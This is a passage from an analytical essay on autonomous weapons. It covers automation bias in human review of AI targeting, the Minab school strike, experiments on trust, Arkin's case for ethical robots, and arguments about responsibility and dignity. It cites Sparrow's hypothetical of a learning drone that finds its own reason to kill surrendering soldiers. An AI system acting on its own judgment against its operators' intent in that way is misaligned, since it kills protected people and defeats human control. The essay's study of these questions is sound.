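A careful review also takes longer. One person can get through the 1,000 recommendations in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, but needs 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, at ten minutes each. A second reviewer who also catches half of the errors could reduce the fifty wrong attacks to 25, but only if the two make different mistakes. If both rely on the same incorrect file, the number could stay at fifty.

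### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime.

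The Pentagon began its own investigation in March but has not published the results, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Public knowledge of the causes comes from anonymous officials involved in that investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest version of their account.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But satellite pictures showed that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that did not feed into the main database.

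Before the attack, staff entered the site and other possible targets into Maven Smart System. The software, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from more than 150 sources and helps staff plan strikes. It cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The officials said that some personnel relied too heavily on its AI and expected it to flag outdated information, though they could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

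No inquiry has established that AI chose the school. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting likewise shows software used within a human process, not a machine deciding to attack. If the officials are right, the software mattered mostly because people wrongly thought it was doing a check. This would be a form of automation bias in which nobody looks for mistakes because no warning appears.

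The officials also blamed the haste of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and cuts to the teams that work on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. A review would have mapped the civilian surroundings, but it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school. The officials' account is therefore not enough to tell how much difference Maven made, because the old label was already wrong and a slower process might have repeated the mistake.

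### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Inquiries look only at failures, so they can't show how often minders judge correctly. Experiments can, but most use civilians and simple tasks.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its answers were random.

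Without the robot's advice, participants were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants reversed their identification in 67% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to a humanlike robot 68% of the time and to a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box 65% of the time.

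The participants deferred to the robot in circumstances where sensible people often do. They were unsure of what they had seen, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The experiment mostly shows that people who get no feedback cannot tell a useless adviser from a good one. Many real minders are in a similar position, because they may learn late, or never, who was in a building they approved for attack.

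Participants were more reluctant to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. Holbrook and his co-authors acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with people who have military or police experience.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task a little closer to a soldier's. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

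After advice from the AI, people who knew least about the technology changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine and that more knowledge corrects this. Two things weaken this conclusion. Some people changed a wrong answer to a right one, so switching is not the same as automation bias. And only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the study's knowledge questions correctly, so the result for the most knowledgeable group probably depends on few people.

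Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin then gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested.

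Cadets and civilians both appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, so the study reports that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure looks too high because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had nothing to reject. The cadets saw AI advice in 44% of their rounds, which makes about 519 trials over the five easier rounds that the analysis covers, close to the 516 it counts. This problem does not affect the finding that cadets are harder to mislead. They started with more correct answers than the civilians, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them.

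The study can't show that military training caused the difference. People who choose West Point may already differ from other students, and the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Cadets are also not yet officers, and the test didn't require them to approve dozens of targets overnight.

Advice can also change judgements that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with a robot or human assistant in a simulated command post. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma in which they had to divide losses between soldiers and civilians. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 48% of the cadets changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for robot and human assistants. When the assistant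 then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again.

This study had no group that answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered. But the similar results for robots and humans suggest that part of what people call automation bias is a general readiness to take advice from a teammate.

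Professionals may do better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. Military minders have expertise and a stake in the result, but often lack time and feedback.

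A review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, reported by Wilson and colleagues, found that humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Pairs beat their better member when that was the human and fell short of it when that was the AI. A pair that falls short of the AI can still beat the human alone. But as software becomes better than people at recognising vehicles or aircraft, a minder who can overrule it may make identification worse, even if the minder remains useful for judgements that the software does not make.

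### Training, slower decisions and independent checks

Supporters of human oversight reply that these failures come from bad arrangements that armies could improve. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army laboratory recommended giving operators effective control and reconsidering how much expertise a crew needs, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The West Point results support training but do not prove that it works, and the curve in the nine-country study suggests that a short course might make people overconfident.

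A slower interface makes people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and others in which such designs reduced overtrust. The task was planning healthy meals, so how well the method works for reviewing a target list is unknown. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the recommendation only when the person asks for it. Both designs would at least record what the minder thought beforehand, so an army could see how often minders defer to the machine.

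Independent checks have better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push people to question the output and verify it themselves. Explanations by the machine are less reliable, because very simple or very demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. If a database wrongly lists a school as a barracks, the software's explanation may repeat the error, but a recent satellite picture might show the playground.

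The checker's judgement also has to stay independent. In three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away, and even extended those mistakes to ambiguous cases. So an analyst who has spent months approving a program's suggestions is not an independent check on it, and an army might do better to rotate its reviewers or have some of them pick out targets without the program.

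Software can also do the second check. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts quoted by NDTV suggested automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a human. Such checks do not get tired, and they may well be better than people at finding a ten-year-old label. However, no independent test of them is public, and users could come to trust the checking software as too many trusted the program it checks.

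All of these remedies take time, though an automatic comparison with a map takes very little. An army planning a strike on a building usually has enough time, and the evidence missed at Minab was years old. A Patriot crew does not, so its best protection is a rule that a commander sets before combat. That could change if engineers can speed up the supervisor, for example with an implant that links the brain to the machine.

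An army could also test its reviewers during exercises by adding false targets to the queue and counting how many they stop. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ben Green, who found no empirical evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively and warned that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed systems and escape blame. Green was writing about government algorithms in general, and a test like this would show whether his criticism also applies to a particular weapon.

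## Whether a machine can follow the law of war on its own

A machine whose recognition software never mistook a tractor for a missile launcher would still have to determine when it could lawfully destroy the launcher. That depends largely on three rules that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out in detail. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the basic rules as binding custom.

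### What the three rules ask of a machine

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. Cameras and radar can often recognise a tank by its shape. But under the treaty, an object can also be military because of its location, purpose or use, and a camera cannot see that the enemy plans to store shells in a barn. People are harder to classify, because a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a fighter gains it by surrendering or being left helpless by wounds. A machine would have to tell a man burying a bomb from a man mending a road. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, so the machine would also need a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

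Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Armies already use software to estimate how many people a bomb would harm, but military advantage has no unit of measurement. Destroying a tank is worth more if it is shelling a platoon than if it has broken down, and the law sets no number of civilian deaths that would be acceptable in either case. A commander can set a limit in advance, for example that the weapon must hold fire if it detects any civilian within 100 metres. The machine then applies a judgment that a human has already made, which covers only the situations that the human thought of.

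The rule on precautions requires attackers, before and during a strike, to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. A drone can take a second look and break off the attack, but it is unlikely to know that another unit has a smaller bomb or that the street will be empty after dark. What is feasible depends on the whole army's options, so a machine with no contact with the army cannot take every feasible precaution.

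### Arkin's case for the robot

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could one day obey the law of war better than human soldiers do, though he does not expect them to obey it perfectly.

His first reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure in a dark doorway may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot can wait, and if the figure turns out to be a gunman, the army loses only a machine. A robot also would not mistreat villagers out of anger over a friend's death. It could combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, including radar that works through walls, and soldiers might behave better beside a machine that records and reports what they do.

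Arkin also hopes that robots could avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe. He gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner.

Arkin's later essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* argues that armies might have a moral duty to use robots if the robots did protect civilians better. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's position that armies should use precision-guided bombs in cities.

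The point about waiting is the most persuasive, but it applies equally to a robot with a human minder, since a remotely piloted robot is just as expendable and its pilot is usually out of danger. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots makes a similar reply to Arkin in *Military and killer robots*, saying that weapons can become more precise while humans keep control. Against this, Arkin cites drone crews blamed for civilian deaths in Afghanistan and a literature on how distance numbs people to killing. So the main thing autonomy adds to remote control is the removal of human emotion and bias.

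Arkin lists motives for killing civilians, taken from the writer Hugo Slim, and calls them alien to artificial intelligence. The list includes revenge and recklessness, but also genocide and the punishment of whole populations, which are often government policies. A government with such a policy could have machines carry it out, and they would do so without reluctance. Arkin acknowledges that armies may not want robots that can refuse an order.

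He also counts soldiers' reluctance to fire as a human failing, citing a wartime study by S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at the enemy in an engagement. Historians dispute Marshall's figure. But reluctance to fire also spares some people who would otherwise die.

### The survey of American troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines that the US Army carried out in Iraq in 2006. About 10% said they had unnecessarily damaged property or hit or kicked a non-combatant. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17% overall thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated someone, which supports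 Arkin's point about emotion.

However, the survey provides little evidence about unlawful killing. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) found that 37% of the soldiers reported insulting or cursing at non-combatants, 13% damaging property needlessly and 6% hitting or kicking someone. These acts happen during house searches and at checkpoints, where an armed drone would not replace a soldier.

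The sample was not typical of the whole force either, because officials said they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat, according to a news report copied in Crooks and Liars' *Lapses found in battlefield ethics* (2007). It may still be a fair sample of the units that armed robots would join. Each unit's own mental health staff handed out the forms, as Cooper, Newton and Yarvis report in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*, so some soldiers may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who said that troops had not acted on their angry thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with the tenth who admitted mistreating someone.

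Published figures also differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Arkin writes that 45% did not agree that they would, implying that 55% would, while Warner and colleagues put the share who would at 44%. Both figures are alarming, but they come from answers to a hypothetical question.

A larger problem for Arkin's argument is that soldiers' conduct can improve. He thinks it unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law amid the horror of battle, even with training. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in Iraq discussed clips from *Platoon*, *Black Hawk Down* and other war films with their soldiers for 60 to 90 minutes in all. Warner and colleagues surveyed random samples of one brigade before and after the discussions. The share reporting needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade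 for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

There was no untrained comparison group, and the second survey asked about a later part of the deployment. Since heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, a quieter few months could explain some of the improvement. But if a short, cheap course produced even half of that improvement, a robot would have to behave better than trained soldiers, not just better than the soldiers of 2006.

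### Intent, weighing and prediction

Human Rights Watch set out the opposing case in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. It gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise fear and play because he has experienced both, but a machine might detect one person running towards it and two armed people.

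This convincingly describes a weak machine, but it does not prove that a better one is impossible. Software does not need to feel fear to learn what frightened people look like, and soldiers misread intentions too. Arkin replies that saying such systems cannot work does not make it true, and he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to them.

Human Rights Watch has a stronger argument about proportionality, which it treats as a case-by-case judgement by a reasonable commander. Better sensors don't settle that judgement. Engineers can check whether software recognised a tank because there is a correct answer. They have no comparable record of how many civilian deaths destroying each tank would justify, and two careful commanders may disagree about the number.

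The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war worldwide, bases its argument more on whether people can predict what a weapon will do. The treaty forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Yet a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. The attack is unlawful unless that person has good grounds to expect the weapon to hit only military targets where and while it operates, even if it happens to hit soldiers. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* records that it has urged states since May 2021 to rule out unpredictable systems. In March 2026 the ICRC described these as weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain (ICRC,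 2026).

Every weapon is partly unpredictable. Gunners know from test firing how widely their shells scatter, though not exactly where each one will land. A commander who sends out a patrol does not know whom it will shoot, but can ask its leader whether he has understood his orders. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon needs to know how often it goes wrong in conditions like those of the mission, though not what it will do on each occasion.

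Following the law of war is easier for some machines than others. *Robots and Respect*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, separates automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun, from complex ones whose behaviour people may have to explain by guessing at the machine's "reasons". His clearest example of the second kind is systems that rely on machine learning. A good test score is weaker evidence that these systems will follow the law, because a small change in the surroundings may alter the result and an enemy will make such changes deliberately.

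Machines running the same software also make the same errors. If one mistakes a farmer's long tool for a rifle, the others will too, whereas soldiers make more varied mistakes. An army could correct every copy at once, but only after someone discovers the error.

### A submarine, a tank and a man with a white sheet

A middle view is that an autonomous weapon may be lawful against one target in one place and unlawful elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that software correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. In a trench system with 380 fighters and 20 civilians, it would mark 361 fighters and one civilian for attack. In a town with 20 fighters and 380 civilians, the same software would mark 19 fighters and 19 civilians.

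Arkin himself has moved towards this view. In a later essay, he supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards, and expects them to work first in narrow situations, alongside soldiers. He has listed three such missions (room clearing, countersniper work and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone), as well as high-intensity war between states. The ICRC would also restrict the duration, scale and area of an attack. But all three missions involve shooting at people, and the ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. Under its proposals for the UN talks, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, which include tanks but not a barn full of shells.

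The UN's disarmament research institute has begun testing autonomous weapons against specific situations. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) introduces the institute's collection of scenarios. Three cases show how much the situation matters.

Most submarines are warships, and in open sea there are usually no civilians nearby unless a merchant ship is passing overhead. The proportionality judgement is therefore nearly the same every time, and nobody has to interpret facial expressions. Arkin's argument and the ICRC's limits both favour allowing an autonomous weapon in this case. The difficulty is identifying whose submarine it is, because sinking a neutral country's submarine could bring that country into the war. The weapon would have to recognise the submarine by its sound, or its commander would need good reason to believe that no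 neutral submarines were in the area. Radio waves travel badly through sea water, so a minder could do little after launch.

If a tank is parked in a village, software may well recognise it as a military object, but it is harder to establish who or what is in the houses around it. Arkin's patient robot could wait for the tank to drive out, but waiting is wrong if the tank is about to fire on a platoon, and the robot may not know that it is. A rule against firing within 200 metres of a house would make the weapon much safer, but it would also let any crew escape attack by parking beside a house. A human minder with a communications link could ask the platoon how urgent the threat is and then decide whether to fire or wait. This case suggests that limiting weapons to military objects is not enough without also limiting where they may be used.

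During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers learned that the buzz of an American Pioneer drone meant shells from a battleship would soon follow. One group waved white bed sheets and undershirts at a Pioneer, the first known surrender to an uncrewed system (Singer, 2009, *Military Robots and the Laws of War*). The drone was unarmed, and people were using it to direct the guns.

An autonomous weapon would have to recognise surrender without human help. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A machine would have to detect raised hands or a dropped rifle, then judge whether they mean surrender. A thermal camera shows heat and not colour, so a white sheet held up as a signal may look like any other cloth. Wounded fighters may be unable to signal, and some fighters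 fake surrender to lure an enemy closer. A machine's ability to wait before firing helps only if it recognises that a person may be surrendering or wounded. Arkin counts recognising such people among the profound technological challenges that remain, and the ICRC says that autonomous weapons struggle with it.

A ban on targeting people would remove most of this problem. But if the crew of a damaged tank climbed out with their hands up as a second drone dived at it, their safety would still depend on the drone recognising that they were surrendering.

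### Whether the law requires a human

The 1977 treaty does not require a person to approve each strike. But it places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters plainly had people in mind. On one reading, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has planned and decided, which satisfies the treaty. On another, somebody must make the judgements about each attack, and a commander who does not know what the weapon will hit has not made them.

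The stricter reading goes further than the text, but a lawful-looking result is not enough to make a strike lawful. Proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects, and precaution concerns what he did to check. A commander who bombs a house without checking may break the law even if only soldiers die, and one who checked carefully may have acted lawfully even if a hidden family is killed. The law therefore requires human judgement at some point before the strike, based on enough knowledge of the target, the place and the weapon. How close to the strike that judgement must come depends on how quickly the knowledge goes out of date, which may take days for an empty stretch of ocean and a minute for a village street.

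Governments have agreed on part of this question. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons states that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. According to the ICRC (2026), a later draft also requires human judgement and control. The peace organisation WILPF reported that some delegations still opposed wording on human control, so it is too early to call a human decision for every attack an accepted legal duty. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* argues that existing law already constrains these weapons, but that states need to spell out the limits.

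### What machines have recognised in the field

The combat record to 2026 does little to settle whether Arkin or his critics are right. There seems to be no public count of how often an autonomous weapon has correctly told fighters from civilians. The hit rates reported from Ukraine mostly measure how well weapons steer to a target, because a pilot had usually already chosen it. The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns involved aircraft, which are easier to tell apart than people.

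Public information also does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack, as Anews notes. If Ukrainian specialists are right about the drone at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, more accurate recognition would not have made that attack lawful, because the first mistake, or crime, was choosing to look for propane tanks.

Researchers could test Arkin's comparison outside war by showing soldiers and software the same recordings of villages, checkpoints and surrenders and counting the errors each makes. Arkin tested his own prototype only in simulation. Recordings would not capture the effect of fear, which is half of his argument, so an army that wanted to rely on that argument would need to test tired soldiers under pressure and compare them with both remotely operated and autonomous robots.

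## Responsibility and dignity: objections that do not depend on accuracy

If researchers ran that comparison and the software mistook no more farmers for fighters and overlooked no more surrenders than a good soldier, an army would have much less need of a minder to catch errors or apply the law. But good soldiers sometimes kill the wrong people, so this machine would too, and someone would still have to be held responsible. Even when it killed the right people, critics would object that no human had decided to kill them or could have spared them.

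### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something we would normally call a war crime. In his example, retold in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an uncrewed aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly, but its software, which learns from experience and forms its own reasons, has found a reason to kill them. A court would try a pilot who did the same.

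Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To fight a war justly, people must be able to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths in it.
2. They cannot fairly blame the programmers, who built the weapon to make choices of its own.
3. They cannot fairly blame the commander, who did not control those choices.
4. They cannot blame the machine, because nobody can punish a machine.
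5. So nobody is responsible for the deaths that the weapon causes.
6. So it is wrong to use the weapon in war.

Philosophers call the situation in the fifth step a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who wrote about machines that learn. We usually hold a machine's designer or owner responsible for its faults because they control how it works. Matthias thought this stops making sense once a machine learns from its surroundings, so we must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

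The premise about just war depends on what "responsible" means. If it means that someone must deserve blame for every wrongful death, no war has ever been just, since a gun crew may aim and maintain its gun properly and a faulty shell may still land on a house. If it means only that someone must explain the decision, compensate the family and change the procedure, the premise is much more plausible, but the commander who launched an autonomous weapon can usually do all of this. Sparrow needs a single meaning of "responsible" that makes the premise true and also rules out the commander.

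His example of the surrendering soldiers comes closest to providing it. When a patrol shoots prisoners against orders, the officer who sent it out may be blameless, but the soldiers who fired are guilty of murder. If the aircraft kills the prisoners instead, the killing is still deliberate, but no person is guilty of murder. The army can apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot try anyone for intending to kill, because no person had that intention. This gap exists only if the machine can form intentions in something like the way a person does.

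The premise that programmers are not to blame is weak when they have been careless. A company that skips tests or hides bad results deserves blame for what follows. The hard case is when everyone has done their work properly, but in an unusual situation the weapon still does something none of them would have approved.

Sparrow does not hold the commander responsible, because officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). One reply is that commanders accept known risks all the time. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong people once in 500 attacks. A commander who orders 500 attacks should expect about one such mistake. She accepts that risk without choosing the victim, much as an artillery officer does when he fires near a village, and she is responsible for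 deciding that the target was worth it. If nobody has measured the risk, she is to blame for launching the weapon recklessly.

This reply works only while the weapon behaves as it did in the tests. If it continues to learn in the field, its behavior may change within weeks. An army could avoid most of this problem by preventing its weapons from learning between tests, but it would then have to recall and retest them whenever the enemy changed tactics.

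The premise about the machine is the least disputed. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. An army can delete or retrain the software, which may prevent the next killing. But a person who goes to prison loses something that matters to him, and there is no sign that current software minds being deleted, though an emulated human brain might.

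*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* challenges the argument differently, by denying that a machine can make genuine decisions without being responsible for any of them. On this view, either the machine is an agent and can answer for what it does, or its "decisions" are really those of the people who designed and deployed it. The second possibility fits present weapons well. If Ukrainian specialists are right about the drone at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, it looked for propane tanks because a person told it to, and that person is responsible.

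It is less convincing as a general rule. A dog can choose to bite a child without being morally responsible for the bite, so a creature can be somewhere between a tool and a person. But people still hold the owner responsible, because he brought the dog to the playground.

Even if nobody could be held responsible for some deaths, Sparrow's conclusion would not follow from that alone. Suppose that good soldiers wrongly kill five people in every 1,000 attacks, that a machine wrongly kills two, and that no one is to blame for those two deaths. An army that rejected the machine for this reason would be accepting three more wrongful deaths so that someone could be held responsible, which would be hard to justify to the three victims. But if the machine also wrongly killed five, the responsibility gap would be a good reason to prefer the soldiers, because courts could punish the guilty ones and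 that could deter others.

### Agreeing in advance who will answer

Several philosophers think that an army can close the gap by deciding beforehand who will be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person accept a prestigious office and in return agree to answer for whatever the weapons do, even if only that agreement connects her to a particular death. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can already close much of the gap, because it distributes responsibility among people of different rank.

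Such an agreement gives the victims' families someone to confront. It also gives the office-holder a strong reason to refuse a badly tested weapon, which may be its greatest benefit. But it does not make her guilty. If a man promised to go to prison for his brother's next burglary, a court that jailed him for it would still be punishing the wrong person. The agreement must also be voluntary, which is more plausible for a general who wants the post than for a lieutenant who is issued the weapon with her orders.

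Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that a person is responsible for a weapon's failure when a fair institution has assigned that responsibility to her. He adapts this approach from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which institutions distribute wealth fairly before he asked what each person owes. Smith likewise starts with institutions rather than with the question of who is to blame.

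Smith gives three reasons for starting with institutions. First, it would be unfair to put the whole burden on an individual. He imagines a drone that uses radar and laser sensors to clear a room ahead of soldiers, and kills a person it wrongly classifies as a fighter. No commander could have followed its calculations in time to stop it. Second, institutions shape the soldiers themselves. Soldiers who rely on drones will come to see the battlefield through them and may feel unable to clear a room without them, just as people stopped memorising telephone numbers once their phones stored them. Third, some values depend on institutions. A soldier who uses a drone has to trust the people who tested it, and civilians need an assurance of protection that doesn't depend on each soldier's good character.

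Smith then distinguishes several ways of holding people to account. The manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, the commander might lose her chance of promotion, and someone else might face criminal charges or public disgrace. To decide who should bear what, he uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose the rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Someone who knew she would run the company might protect companies, but someone who might turn out to be a young lieutenant would demand that politicians, contractors and testers also face consequences. She would not exempt lieutenants entirely, in case she was the one who suffered for their mistakes.

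Responsibility extends to people whom a criminal court would never consider. Smith has seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to rehearse battles, which indirectly affect what weapons the military buys. The simulations contain no civilians. If a weapon later kills civilians because nobody had planned for them, the people responsible include some who have never been near a war.

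Critics can object that Smith says who will bear the consequences, whereas Sparrow asked who did wrong. But societies often hold people to account without proving personal fault. A navy may remove a captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep, and an employer may have to pay for damage that a driver causes. People accept these burdens along with a position. Prison is different, and in the case of the surrendering soldiers Smith's institutions could assign every consequence except guilt for murder. That seems to me tolerable if the case is very rare, but not if an army learns that it can have prisoners killed without anyone going to jail.

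When humans make the decisions, someone can be held responsible, but this does not ensure that anyone will be. Smith's proposal also needs institutions willing to blame themselves, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Minab strike, which is not an encouraging sign.

### The minder who is there to take the blame

An army that wants someone to blame has an easier option than Smith's, which is to seat a person at a console, have her approve each attack, and blame her when one goes wrong. Critics call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the rest.

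The charge is serious because it turns the main argument for a minder against her. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 seconds for each name, the time officers reportedly spent when using Lavender, and her commander accepts that some names will be wrong. Like many people in the experiments, she defers to the machine. If she approves a wrong name, she has done what the system was designed to make her do. Her name is on the approval, although the commander who set the time limit and the standard had far more influence on the death.

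*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* counts it as a gap when the law holds the wrong person liable, as well as when it holds nobody liable. So holding a minder liable who has no power over what happens hides the responsibility gap without closing it. Davidovic's clear but arbitrary assignment of responsibility can therefore be enough only if the person knowingly accepts the role and has some of that power.

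Civilian law shows how organisations can benefit from involving a human in name only. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's data-protection rules give people a right to an explanation only when a decision rests "solely on automated processing". A company that adds a reviewer may escape the duty to explain, whether or not the reviewer does anything. A proposed EU law on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which Wilson and colleagues describe as an incentive to claim human involvement. These rules do not apply to armies at war, but armies face the same temptation to make that claim.

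None of this is an argument against minders who have real power. Blaming a minder is fair if she had time to look, information that did not come from the machine, and authority to refuse without harming her career. An outsider could check whether minders have that authority by asking how many attacks they rejected in the past year, and what happened to those who rejected the most. If minders never rejected an attack, the army should look for responsibility higher in the chain of command.

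### The dignity argument

Many critics would still object to autonomous weapons even if an officer were responsible for every death they caused. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has campaigned for a ban, writes that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Kahn 2022, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*). Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, based his objection on the right to a dignified life. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names both among the main proponents of the dignity argument, along with the legal scholars Bonnie Docherty and Ozlem Ulgen.

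Dignity here means a high moral standing that people have because they are people, for instance because they can govern their own lives. It does not mean looking dignified. The argument is that an enemy soldier keeps this standing even when it is lawful to kill him. To kill him without denying that standing, someone must recognise him as a person and decide that his life has to be taken. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person, so being killed by one denies his standing even if he is the right target and dies instantly.

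Leonard Kahn (not the Kahn of the West Point study) explains the intuition with a derelict university building full of disease-carrying vermin. Most people would be happy to send in an autonomous robot to exterminate them. Many would feel differently if the building were full of enemy soldiers, even if the robot made no mistakes. On this view, sending the robot against soldiers expresses contempt for them by treating them as something to clear away.

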